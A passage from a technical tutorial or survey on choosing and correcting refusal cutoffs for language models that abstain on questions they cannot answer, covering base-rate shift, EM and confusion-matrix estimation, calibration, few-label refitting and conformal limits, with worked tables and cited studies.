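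He and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the accuracy target. Averaged over eight benchmarks, its refusal rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent as the target went from 0.1 to 0.9, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 percent. Whether it met the target depended strongly on the questions. The next table gives the average shortfall over ten targets from 0 to 0.9, where shortfall is how far the accuracy of the answers fell below the target.

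| Model and questions | Accuracy when it must answer | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, all benchmarks pooled | 57.4% | 0.013 |
| 4B, SimpleQA | 4.8% | 0.381 |
| 30B, all benchmarks pooled | 64.1% | 0.001 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 8.3% | 0.368 |

The pooled result looks almost perfect because the model answers easy questions far more accurately than the target requires, which offsets its lower accuracy on hard ones. If users asked only questions like those in SimpleQA, the same model would miss nearly every target by a wide margin. Accuracy among answers is one minus selective risk, so it depends on the mix of questions even when a model is trained to control it.

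A stricter implicit cutoff would probably not be enough on SimpleQA. If He and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model missed every target above zero, its shortfall implies that about 9 percent of its answers were right on average. The same calculation gives almost the same figure for a comparison model trained without any reward for refusing. On the researchers' score, which penalises wrong answers, the first model lost 0.13 points per question and the comparison model lost 0.31, so the first must have refused many more questions. The answers it still gave were hardly more accurate, as happens when a model is poor at ranking these questions by how likely it is to answer them correctly.

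### The share of unknown questions in the training data

A simpler way to teach refusal is to fine-tune a model on questions with "I don't know" as the target reply. The share of these examples then acts as a cutoff, much as rebalancing a classifier's training data can have the same effect as changing its error weights. Suppose fine-tuning worked perfectly, so that the model refused whenever a question was more likely to be unknown than known, given the training mix. If its internal score were the strong readout, the training share would produce the following refusal rates.

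| Unknown share in training | Implicit cutoff | Correct refusal rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.10 | 46% | 2% |
| 22% | −0.63 | 64% | 5% |
| 30% | −0.42 | 72% | 8% |
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |

The AUROC is 0.92 in every row. A team that doubled the number of refusal examples and saw correct refusals rise could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had become better at recognising unknown questions.

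*FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a model for answering banking questions from retrieved documents, reports a real example of this trade-off. The developers varied the share of training questions whose documents lacked the answer from 10 to 30 percent, in two-point steps, and found the best balance at 22 percent. With too few of these questions, the model gave unsupported answers, and above 26 percent it refused many questions that the documents did answer. The direction of the effect agrees with the table, but 22 percent is unlikely to be right for every system because the best share should depend on the base rate in use and the penalty for a wrong answer.

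Developers need to measure refusals of both answerable and unanswerable questions to see whether a new training mix has done more than move the cutoff. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) plots precision against recall for models fine-tuned with different shares of known material, using tests with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Models that differ only in their implicit cutoff lie along one curve, while a model that better distinguishes the two kinds of question lies above it.

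Developers also set a cutoff when they decide which training questions count as unknown. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes the common method, in which developers measure how often the model answers each training question correctly and replace the target answer with "I don't know" if that rate is below a chosen limit. Models trained this way refused far too many questions they could answer. The study gives two reasons. Questions that the model represents similarly can fall on opposite sides of the limit, so the model is trained to answer one and refuse the other. The model may also learn to answer a question during fine-tuning while the target for that question is still "I don't know". Lowering the share of refusal examples might reduce the number of false refusals, but it would not remove either cause.

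The share also doesn't show which unknown questions the examples cover. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly and 1,000 that had led to one type of made-up answer, with refusals as the new targets for the second group. The hidden states for these made-up answers were similar, so the model could learn a common pattern for refusing. For another type of made-up answer, the hidden states varied with the subject of the question, and the tuned model refused only 33 percent of the questions that had led to it.

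## Correcting the cutoff without labels from the new questions

The developers of the product assistant have 1,000 labelled test questions, half of them unknown, and an unlabelled log of customer questions. They can score every question in the log and see how the overall distribution of scores has changed, but they cannot tell which questions are known and which are unknown. Any correction therefore has to assume something about how scores are distributed within each class. If that assumption is wrong, the corrected cutoff can perform worse than the old one.

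### When the new base rate is known

Sometimes developers can get the new base rate from elsewhere. For example, the records of the faulty search index described earlier would show how many questions now lack evidence. The developers can then add the offset to the log-odds of each calibrated probability, or move the cutoff by the same amount. This correction is right under label shift but can do harm when the mix of topics changes, as in the earlier two-topic example.

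The base rate estimate doesn't have to be exact. The next table uses the strong readout from the earlier examples, with equal penalties and a true base rate of 5 percent.

| Assumed base rate | Cutoff | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correction) | 0 | 84.1% |
| 20% | −0.69 | 93.8% |
| 10% | −1.10 | 95.6% |
| 5% (correct) | −1.47 | 96.0% |
| 2.5% | −1.83 | 95.8% |

Using an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two loses less than half a percentage point. Even a guess of 20 percent recovers most of the loss, so a rough estimate is useful.

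### Estimating the base rate from probabilities

If nobody knows the new base rate, developers can estimate it from the readout's probabilities. Simply averaging the probabilities that each question is unknown gives too high an estimate if unknown questions have become rare, because the readout learned its probabilities when half of the questions were unknown. The developers would have to correct the probabilities before averaging them, but that correction requires the new base rate.

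Expectation-maximisation (EM) solves this by alternating between the two. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published the algorithm for this problem in 2002. Let uᵢ be the readout's probability that question i is unknown, π the old base rate and π̂ the current estimate of the new one, which starts at π. The first step corrects every probability for the current estimate:

uᵢ′ = (π̂/π) · uᵢ / [(π̂/π) · uᵢ + ((1 − π̂)/(1 − π)) · (1 − uᵢ)].

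The second step replaces the estimate with the average of the corrected probabilities:

new π̂ = (u₁′ + u₂′ + … + uₙ′) / n.

Suppose the log contains ten questions. The readout gives two of them a 0.90 probability of being unknown, one 0.50 and seven 0.10. The old base rate is 50 percent.

| | Two questions | One question | Seven questions | New estimate of π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 30.0% |
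| Iteration 2 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 22.1% |
| After convergence | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 15.3% |

The first iteration leaves the probabilities unchanged, with an average of 0.30, because the estimated base rate still equals the old one. The second iteration multiplies the odds that each question is unknown by 0.30/0.70, and the average falls to 0.22. The algorithm stops when the average of the corrected probabilities equals the base rate used to correct them. With λ = 1, the system then refuses the two questions with a corrected probability of 0.62 and answers the other eight.

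Alexandari and colleagues prove that EM maximises a concave likelihood, so it can't get stuck at a local peak. Each iteration takes only one pass through the probabilities. But ten questions are far too few for a reliable estimate. If one of the two questions at 0.90 had been at 0.10 instead, the estimate would have been 1.4 percent.

### Estimating it from the refusal rate

A second estimate doesn't need probabilities, only a count of refusals. Under label shift, the correct refusal rate C and the false refusal rate F stay the same, so the share of all questions that the system refuses is πC + (1 − π)F. Solving for the base rate gives

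estimated base rate = (observed refusal rate − F) / (C − F).

With the old cutoff, the product assistant refuses 193 of 1,000 customer questions. Its test set gave C = 84.1 percent and F = 15.9 percent, so the estimate is (0.193 − 0.159) / (0.841 − 0.159), or 5 percent.

With more than two classes, the same calculation inverts the confusion matrix, the table of how often the system assigns each true class to each predicted class. Lipton, Wang and Smola used this calculation in black box shift learning in 2018, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) credits the estimate to Vucetic and Obradovic. Black box shift learning then retrains the model with new class weights, but a refusal system can skip that step and use the estimate to move its cutoff.

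The estimate has C − F in its denominator, so any error in the observed refusal rate or in F has a larger effect when the score separates the classes poorly and that difference is small. The next table gives the standard error of the estimate for three readouts, each with a cutoff midway between its class means. The true base rate is 5 percent, and the developers have 1,000 customer questions and 500 labelled test questions of each class.

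| Readout's AUROC | C | F | C − F | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 68 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.76 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 38 points | 6.4 points |
| 0.56 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 8 points | 33 points |

For the readout with an AUROC of 0.56, the estimate is useless. If the score is random, C equals F and the formula divides by zero. EM fails in the same situation, because if a readout gives every question the old base rate as its probability, EM stays at its starting estimate. Poor ranking therefore makes the best cutoff harder to find without labels, in addition to causing a loss that no cutoff can remove.

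Collecting more customer questions reduces the standard error only up to a point. Even with an unlimited log, the strong readout's standard error would be 2.3 points, because F is estimated from only 500 labelled known questions. A small log can also make the estimated base rate negative, which is impossible for a true base rate. With 100 customer questions, this happens about one time in six, when the strong readout refuses fewer than 15.9 percent of them.

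Black box shift learning replaces negative estimates with zero. This is risky for a refusal system, because an estimated share of zero for unknown questions means the system should answer everything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* describes two ways to make such estimates more stable. Regularised learning under label shifts penalises large estimated changes, while a method by Sulc and Matas adds a prior distribution over the class shares, which can keep the estimated shares away from zero.

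With a larger log, an estimate below 0 or above 100 percent is a useful warning. In the earlier transfer from SQuAD to MuSiQue, Llama's readout refused 91 percent of questions at its old cutoff. If the readout was equally accurate on both classes of SQuAD questions (about 83 percent), the formula gives a base rate of 112 percent. The same calculation for the transfer from MuSiQue to SQuAD gives about −25 percent. Both results show, without new labels, that the scores within the classes have changed.

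### Why the probabilities must be calibrated first

EM assumes the readout's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a readout gives only two values, high or low. When half of all questions are unknown, 80 percent of the questions with the high value are unknown, as are 20 percent of those with the low value, so the calibrated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the share of unknown questions then falls to 5 percent, 23 percent of questions get the high value.

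| Probabilities the readout gives | EM's estimate of the base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (calibrated) | 5% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (overconfident) | 16% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (underconfident) | 0% |

All three versions put the questions in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. The underconfident version fails because it implies that 30 percent of known questions get the high value. Only 23 percent of customer questions do, so EM estimates the share of unknown questions as zero.

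With two values, EM gives the same answer as the refusal-rate formula, but it takes C and F from the probabilities instead of measuring them. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe a similar general difference, in which one method calibrates through the confusion matrix and EM relies on a separate calibration step. The refusal-rate formula therefore works with uncalibrated scores. If the probabilities are calibrated, though, EM is more precise because it uses each probability's value, not just which side of the cutoff it falls on. For the strong readout at π = 5 percent, the error from sampling 1,000 customer questions is 1.2 points with EM and 1.8 points with the refusal rate.

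Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and eye scans. EM beat both black box shift learning and its regularised version once they had calibrated the probabilities with a method that can correct a bias towards one class. With two classes, this method is Platt scaling, which some refusal systems already use. The calibration needs labels only for the old questions.

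The old base rate in EM's formula also needs care. Suppose a readout gives half of the test questions a 0.7 probability of being unknown and the other half 0.1. These average 0.4, although half of the questions are really unknown. If developers enter the true figure of 0.5 as π and run EM on more questions from the same source, it reports a base rate of 19 percent even though nothing has changed. If they enter 0.4, EM stays at 0.4 and makes no correction. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this holds in general and recommend using the readout's average probability on the validation set. When they used the share of labels instead, and the calibration method couldn't correct bias, EM performed poorly and sometimes did harm. (The 0.4 isn't the true base rate, but EM's correction depends on how far its estimate moves from that starting value.)

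EM can't correct probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, because multiplying the odds leaves both unchanged. Developers who use agreement between samples as a probability will have this problem whenever all the samples agree.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere propose an alternative that only needs the most probable class for each item to be right. It first estimates the base rate by counting the predicted classes among the items classified with most confidence, then works through the rest in order of confidence and updates the estimate after each one. In their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, it consistently beat EM. It assumes an accurate classifier that is very confident about most items, and many refusal readouts don't meet that assumption. Its final estimate is a count of predicted classes, which is biased when the classes overlap. For example, with the best cutoff at π = 5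 percent, the strong readout refuses only 22 of 1,000 questions although 50 are unknown, so counting refusals would give a base rate of 2.2 percent.

### Median and quantile cutoffs

The corrections so far assume that each class keeps its old scores. Developers can instead assume that all scores have moved by the same amount while the base rate has stayed the same. Median-centring subtracts the median of the new scores from each new score, which is the same as putting the cutoff at the new median. More generally, a quantile cutoff refuses a fixed share of questions, such as the lowest-scoring 30 percent, whatever their scores are.

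These methods need no probabilities or labels. They cancel any offset exactly, and a quantile cutoff also cancels any other change of scale that keeps the questions in the same order. But they fix the refusal rate. If half of the test questions were unknown and the cutoff is at the median, the system refuses 500 of every 1,000 customer questions even when only 50 are unknown. At least 450 of those refusals are mistakes, even if the score ranks the questions perfectly.

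The next table compares accuracy under the two assumptions for the strong readout, which starts with a cutoff of 0 and half of the questions unknown. The base-rate correction estimates the base rate from the refusal rate and applies the offset.

| What changed | Old cutoff | Base-rate correction | Median cutoff | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate falls to 5% | 84.1% | 96.0% | 54.7% | 96.0% |
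| All scores drop by 1 | 73.9% | 59.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Both | 52.4% | 49.8% | 54.7% | 96.0% |

Each method is ideal for one change and worse than doing nothing for the other. When all scores drop by 1, the system refuses 74 percent of questions instead of 50. The formula assumes that all the extra refusals come from unknown questions, so it estimates a base rate of 85 percent. The correction raises the cutoff to 0.87, when it should have fallen to −1. EM also raises the cutoff, because lower scores increase the average probability that a question is unknown.

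When both changes happen together, their effects on the refusal rate nearly cancel, and it rises only from 50 to 52 percent. The estimated base rate is 53 percent, so the developers see nothing unusual, even though the system now wrongly refuses half of the known questions.

The spread of the scores can help here because an offset doesn't affect it. For the strong readout, the overall variance is 1 + 4π(1 − π), where π is the base rate. This is 2 at a base rate of 50 percent and 1.19 at 5 percent. A sharp fall in variance would show that one class has become rare, and the longer tail of the distribution would show which one. But this works only if the scores within each class keep the same spread and the classes are far enough apart for the base rate to affect the overall variance.

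A quantile cutoff makes sense when the refusal rate itself is the constraint, for example if refused questions go to staff who can handle 200 a day. A cutoff chosen to fit that workload may not give the best trade-off between the two kinds of mistake.

### Tests on language models in 2026

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested EM on a detection task. They asked Jev, the commercial model from the earlier bank example, whether another model's output showed a particular failure, such as following an instruction hidden in a document. The system flagged the output if the probability Jev returned was at least 0.5. Flagging is the equivalent of refusing here.

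Correcting for the base rate with expectation-maximization (EM) made Jev's results worse, although the conditions had looked ideal for it. Jev's median AUROC over 31 benchmarks was 0.886. Its probabilities were close to calibrated across the pooled benchmarks, but within a single benchmark the average probability typically differed from the true share of failures by about 12 percentage points.

| Method | Median F1 | Benchmarks where it did no better than flagging everything |
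|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 0.5, no correction | 0.706 | 8 of 31 |
| EM, old base rate set to 0.5 | 0.571 | 18 of 31 |
| EM, old base rate set to Jev's average probability (0.34) | 0.690 | 15 of 31 |

The ranking was good enough for a much better result, since the best cutoff for each benchmark gave a median F1 of 0.849. A cutoff fitted on just ten labelled items reached 0.793.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the scores don't reveal a simple change in base rate. One benchmark suggests what went wrong. It tests whether an attacker can talk a model into granting access, and 46 percent of its items are failures. Jev ranked the items very well (an AUROC of 0.953), but its F1 of 0.095 at a cutoff of 0.5 means it caught only about 5 percent of the failures. Nearly all of its scores were therefore too low, as in the second row of the table for the strong readout. Low scores would lead EM to estimate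 that failures are rare and lower the scores further. This is only a likely explanation, because the researchers don't report EM's effect on each benchmark.

Using Jev's own average as the old base rate, instead of 0.5, removed most of the damage, which fits the advice of Alexandari and colleagues. F1 also makes EM's failure look somewhat worse than it is, because a cutoff of 0.5 is not the best one for F1 even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In this study the best cutoff would have been about 0.42.

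EM did better in the resampling experiments by Iqbal and colleagues, where only the class frequencies changed. They averaged Jev's calibration error (ECE) over 50 new class mixes, using Jev's average prediction on development data as the old class frequencies. EM lowered the error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated. The effect was not statistically significant on the other three datasets. When the class frequencies stayed the same, EM changed the error on financial sentiment and hate speech by less than half a percentage point.

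EM was harmful when it started from the true class frequencies. On financial sentiment, Jev's calibration error was 0.107 without a correction, 0.089 when EM started from Jev's average prediction, and 0.172 when it started from the true frequencies. The true frequencies are the right starting point only for a model whose probabilities are unbiased. Jev's were biased, with an average probability of 41 percent for the neutral class, although 59.5 percent of the development examples were neutral.

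Calibrating on the old labelled examples helped far more than EM alone. On hate speech, Jev's error under shift fell from 0.271 to 0.254 with EM alone, and to 0.071 with calibration followed by EM. Most of this gain came from correcting errors that predated the shift. Calibration takes almost no extra work for developers who already have a labelled test set, so it makes sense to do it before trying to estimate a base rate.

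Another way to correct a model's bias without labels is to divide each probability by the one the model gives to an input with no content, such as "N/A". On financial sentiment, this raised Jev's calibration error under shift from 0.107 to 0.472. A model's preference on an empty input is evidently a poor guide to its bias on real inputs.

The two studies disagree about EM partly because Iqbal and colleagues resampled their data so that the label-shift assumption held. They call their results an optimistic case for this kind of correction. The benchmarks in *Just Ask Jev* differ in subject, format and type of failure, so the scores within each class could change too. New users of a refusal system may well change both the share of unknown questions and the scores within each class. Iqbal and colleagues also measured calibration error for this comparison, not the quality of decisions at a cutoff.

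Neither study tests refusal for lack of knowledge. In the closest of the 31 benchmarks in *Just Ask Jev*, the task is to judge whether a model has stated high confidence in a wrong answer. Jev's AUROC there was 0.893 and its F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 was 0.741, but Guo and colleagues give no separate EM result for this benchmark.

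## Correcting the cutoff with a few labelled questions

If the developers of the product assistant label some customer questions, they no longer have to assume which kind of shift took place. They label a question by letting the model answer it and checking the answer. They use the labels only to place the cutoff and leave the readout unchanged.

The simplest method is to try every cutoff on the labelled questions and keep the one with the lowest loss. The alternative is Platt scaling, which fits the curve

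P(known | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

by choosing two numbers, the slope a and the intercept b. With penalty λ for a wrong answer, the system then answers when s > (log λ − b) / a.

For the strong readout on the balanced test set, the slope a is 2 and the intercept b is 0. If the base rate falls to 5 percent, b rises to 2.94. If all scores drop by 1 instead, b rises to 2, and if both happen, it rises to 4.94. The slope stays at 2 in all three cases, so the developers can keep it and fit only the intercept. This works even when both changes happen together, where the corrections without labels failed. The developers need a new slope only if the readout has become better or worse at separating the classes. For example, if the class means move to −0.5 and +0.5, the slope falls to 1.

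### How many labels are enough

Suppose all scores have dropped by 1 and half of the questions are still unknown. Accuracy is 73.9 percent with the old cutoff and 84.1 percent with the best one. If the developers fit the intercept on 20 random labelled questions, the cutoff is typically about a third of a standard deviation from the best position, and accuracy averages about 83 percent. Twenty labels are enough because the developers need to estimate only one number, and because the loss curve is flat near its minimum, so a small error in the cutoff barely lowers accuracy.

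Twenty labels are far too few when unknown questions are rare. At π = 5 percent, 36 percent of random samples of 20 contain no unknown questions. With such a sample, the fitted intercept grows without limit and the system answers everything.

A sample of 200 contains about ten unknown questions. If the old slope still holds, fitting the intercept on this sample gives an accuracy that is, on average, within about a tenth of a percentage point of the best. Searching for the best cutoff is less reliable because only four or five of the 200 questions score below the best cutoff of −1.47, so a couple of unusual questions can change the chosen cutoff a lot.

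Measuring how well the system refuses is harder still. With ten unknown questions, an observed correct refusal rate of 84 percent has a standard error of

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 10) = 0.116,

or nearly 12 points, so the true rate could easily be 65 percent or 95 percent. The false refusal rate has a standard error of under 3 points because it comes from about 190 known questions. To get the same precision for correct refusals, the developers would need about 190 unknown questions, which means labelling some 3,800 random ones.

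### Adding unknown questions on purpose

Collecting extra unknown questions makes better use of the labels. If the same 200 labels cover 100 known and 100 unknown questions, both refusal rates have a standard error of at most about 4 percentage points.

The extra questions must resemble the unknown questions that customers ask. Questions with their passages deleted are a poor substitute, because Zhang and colleagues' probes detected them much more easily. A log of questions that support staff could not answer from the product documents would be a better source.

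Choosing questions by their scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developers label 100 questions that the assistant refused and 100 that it answered. They will find about 23 unknown questions instead of ten, but only one will be among the answered questions. Each answered question in the sample stands for about eight in the log, so the estimated correct refusal rate would be 100 percent if they found none there and 72 percent if they found two. The standard error is about 14 points, slightly worse than with a random sample.

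If a sample contains extra unknown questions, the developers have to correct its base rate before they choose a cutoff. If they fit the cutoff to the 100 known and 100 unknown questions without this correction, they get 0 again, which is right only 84.1 percent of the time at π = 5 percent. They can either give each known question 19 times the weight of an unknown one or add log 19 = 2.94 to the fitted intercept. Either correction moves the cutoff to −1.47 and raises accuracy to 96.0 percent.

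The true base rate, π, has to come from a random sample or another record. If π is 5 percent, a random sample of 200 questions estimates it with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough because the correction needs only a rough estimate. It is therefore sensible to estimate π from random questions and the two refusal rates from a sample with extra unknown questions.

### Eight labelled videos

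Ben-Ami and colleagues tested how much a few labels help when a probe for video evidence is used on new footage. They fitted the probe on a dataset in which 69 percent of the windows were ready, meaning they contained the evidence, and applied it to OVO-Bench, where 13 percent were. The AUROC was 0.748, but the probe classified 99.3 percent of the windows as ready, so its accuracy was 13.8 percent.

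They then fitted a new cutoff on eight randomly chosen videos, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 200 times. The table gives the average accuracy on four of their twelve test sets. Youden's J is again the difference between the two refusal rates, and "always wait" means treating every window as not ready.

| Test set | Ready | Old cutoff | New cutoff, Youden's J | New cutoff, fitted intercept | Best cutoff | Always wait |
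|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 13.8% | 69.6% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 57.6% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 67.4% | 65.2% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 47.2% | 59.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

On seven test sets with a shifted base rate, the old cutoff was on average 23.3 points less accurate than the best one. Correcting it with eight labelled videos closed 92.7 percent of that gap. OVO-Bench has about 93 scored windows per video, so eight videos provide about 750 labelled windows. These carry less information than 750 independent questions would, because windows from the same video resemble one another.

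A system that always waits (last column) is about as accurate as the probe with its best cutoff, so the new cutoff helped mostly by stopping the probe from answering too early. When answering too early and missing a chance to answer count equally, the probe's ranking could add little at this base rate. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.748 would be only about 0.2 points more accurate than always waiting on OVO-Bench. The gain would be larger if missing a chance to answer counted more than answering too early.

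Youden's J did much worse by this measure because it weights the two classes equally. On OVO-Bench, this amounts to treating a false refusal as 6.7 times as bad as a premature answer. That cutoff would suit someone with those priorities, but not someone who wants the fewest mistakes. On NExT-GQA, Youden's J did worse than the old cutoff.

Refitting the cutoff with the new labels reduced accuracy on the other five test sets, which were balanced. The old cutoff was already within 0.8 points of the best one on average, so refitting could improve accuracy very little, and a small sample always adds some error. For the strong readout on balanced questions, fitting the intercept on n independent labels lowers accuracy by about 27/n points on average. If the old cutoff loses 0.8 points, a refit therefore needs at least 35 labels before it is likely to help on average. With fewer labels, developers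 should keep the old cutoff unless the labels show a large loss.

### Ten labelled items

Guo and colleagues refitted Jev's cutoff using ten labels per benchmark, which closed about 60 percent of the gap in median F1 between the default cutoff and the best possible one. More labels added little. Median F1 was 0.793 with ten labels, 0.797 with twenty and 0.803 with fifty, although only 26 of the 31 benchmarks were large enough for the fifty-label test.

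The median hides large differences between benchmarks, which the researchers grouped by the source of their labels. They call a label validated if a rule derives it from a known right answer, or if someone has checked the scorer against human judgements. (The table leaves out three benchmarks with faulty labels.)

| Source of labels | Benchmarks | Median F1, cutoff 0.5 | Median F1, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
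| Other rules | 4 | 0.535 | 0.829 |
| Language model as judge | 16 | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| Validated | 8 | 0.721 | 0.684 |

Jev ranked items very well on the four benchmarks in the first row, but its scores were too low, so a new cutoff helped a lot. On one of them, the access-granting test described earlier, a cutoff fitted on half of the items raised F1 from 0.095 to 0.928. On the validated benchmarks, as on the balanced video sets, the default cutoff left too little room for a new one to help. It was already about as good as a cutoff fitted on half of the items, and a cutoff fitted on ten labels typically lowered F1 by 0.025.

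Correcting the cutoff with a few labelled questions is also harder when one class is rare. One privacy benchmark has 35 failures among 300 items, so more than a quarter of random samples of ten contain no failure. Even fitting the cutoff on half of the items lowered F1 slightly, from 0.338 to 0.325. On another, with 18 failures among 98 items, doing the same lowered F1 from 0.706 to 0.550.

### When the right answer is missing from the menu

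A cutoff can also go wrong in a multiple-choice system that has an explicit option to refuse. Zhong, Li and Lai (2026), in *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, gave Jev sums such as 674 + 27 − 60 with three possible results and a fourth option, "None". When the right result was on the menu, Jev chose it 99 percent of the time. When it was missing, Jev chose "None" only 7 percent of the time and otherwise picked a wrong number. (The sums themselves always have an answer, so "unknown" here means only that the menu lacks it.)

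Jev chooses the option with the highest probability, so it picks "None" only when "None" is more probable than each of the three numbers. But "None" usually had a higher probability when the right result was missing than when it was present, even if it didn't come first. Zhong and colleagues therefore rejected all three numbers whenever the probability of "None" reached a cutoff, and otherwise took the most probable number. They chose the cutoff using 20 separate problems, each shown once with the right result and once without it, and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

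| Task | New cutoff for "None" | Right answer present: correct | Right answer missing: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.03 | 99% → 97% | 7% → 79% |
| Purchase totals | 0.03 | 94% → 86% | 24% → 79% |
| Time | 0.13 | 100% → 100% | 61% → 90% |
| Counting | 0.09 | 98% → 95% | 91% → 98% |

Forty labelled menus were enough for arithmetic because the classes were balanced and the old decision rule was far off. But the researchers chose these cutoffs for a setting where half of the menus lack the right answer. The purchase cutoff correctly rejects 55 more of every 100 menus without the right answer, but loses 8 correct choices per 100 menus with it. It reduces total mistakes only if more than about 13 percent (8/63) of menus lack the answer. If only 5 percent lack it, accuracy falls by almost 5 percentage points. For the arithmetic cutoff, gains and losses balance when about 3 percent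 of menus lack the answer.

Some of the remaining loss on arithmetic came from how the researchers asked the question. When they used Jev's built-in yes-or-no question type to have it judge each number separately, with the default cutoff of 0.5, it rejected all three numbers on 99 percent of menus without the right answer and handled 97 percent of the other menus correctly. Developers who can change the question format should try doing so as well as moving the cutoff.

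### Labels from a different domain

Labels can help even if they come from neither the old questions nor the new ones. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied this early on in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, a small language model of the time, to find answers in SQuAD passages, and tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. The model was overconfident on the other datasets, so a single cutoff on its probabilities let through too many wrong answers to questions from those datasets.

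Kamath and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict whether the model's answer was right. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of five other datasets, and the test included questions from a different one of the five. The results are averages over all 20 such pairs of training and test datasets.

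| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Adding the other dataset to the language model's own training data helped less, giving 51.8 percent coverage at 80 percent accuracy. Running the model 30 times with random parts switched off and averaging its probabilities gave 57.5 percent coverage without extra labels, but took 30 times as much compute.

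These gains come from a better ranking, because the classifier changes the order of the questions. The researchers calculated each coverage figure at the cutoff that worked best on the test questions, which a developer could not find without labels. A system using the new score would therefore still need a cutoff for its own mix of questions. The classifier also needed thousands of labels, many more than refitting a cutoff requires, though developers could collect them before the new users arrive.

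### Limits on false refusals

Developers can use the labels to improve a cutoff on average, and also to guarantee a limit on one kind of mistake. Whether the guarantee still holds when the base rate changes depends on which kind of mistake they limit.

Suppose the developers want the system to refuse at most a share α of known questions. They take n labelled known questions, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and put the cutoff at the k-th lowest, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. If a new known question comes from the same source as the n labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. It falls below the cutoff only if it takes one of the lowest k places. The probability of that is k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

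With 99 known questions and α = 5 percent, k is 5, so the cutoff is the fifth-lowest score. At least 19 known questions are needed, because with fewer, k is zero and the system can never refuse. The scores don't have to be probabilities or follow any particular distribution. The limit holds on average over possible samples. With 99 questions, the actual false refusal rate typically differs from 5 percent by about 2 points.

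This argument does not depend on π or the unknown questions. If a change in traffic alters only the base rate, the limit therefore still holds and the developers need no new labels. The same argument, applied to the scores of unknown questions, gives a limit on the share of those questions that the system answers.

### Limits on selective risk

Users may care more about selective risk. With C and F again standing for the correct and false refusal rates, the odds that an answer is wrong are

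[π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − C) / (1 − F)].

Under label shift, the second factor stays the same, so the odds of a wrong answer are proportional to the odds that a question is unknown. The next table shows this for two cutoffs on the strong readout. One limits false refusals to 5 percent, and the other gives a selective risk of 5 percent on the balanced test set.

| | π = 5% | π = 50% | π = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
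| Cutoff −0.64: false refusal rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Cutoff −0.64: selective risk | 2.0% | 27.6% | 60.3% |
| Cutoff 0.91: false refusal rate | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Cutoff 0.91: selective risk | 0.3% | 5.0% | 17.4% |

The cutoff of 0.91 breaks its limit when unknown questions become more common. When they become rare, it meets the limit easily but makes the system refuse nearly half of the questions it could answer. The cutoff of −0.64 meets its own limit throughout but does not limit wrong answers, which make up most of the system's replies at π = 80 percent.

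Other changes can break both limits. If all scores drop by 1, the cutoff of −0.64 refuses 26 percent of known questions. A new mix of topics can also break them. In the two-topic example, the false refusal rate was 3.6 percent when 90 percent of questions were on topic A and 25 percent when the topics were equally common, so a 5 percent limit that held on the first mix would fail on the second.

### Conformal methods and what they assume

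The method for limiting false refusals is a simple case of conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to turn almost any score into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee requires the labelled and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Independent questions from one unchanging source satisfy this. A limit on false refusals requires only the known questions to be exchangeable, but a limit on selective risk requires this of the whole mix of known and unknown questions, so a change in base rate breaks the assumption.

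Many conformal methods construct a set of possible answers that contains the right one for, say, 90 percent of all questions. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, explain why this isn't enough for a system that acts only on informative sets. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets miss the right answer, and 600 sets are useless because they include every possible answer. Those 600 can't miss, so all 100 misses are among the 400 sets the system acts on, and its selective risk is 25 percent. They also give a procedure that limits the expected error rate among the selected cases for any finite sample size, if all examples are independent and come from the same distribution.

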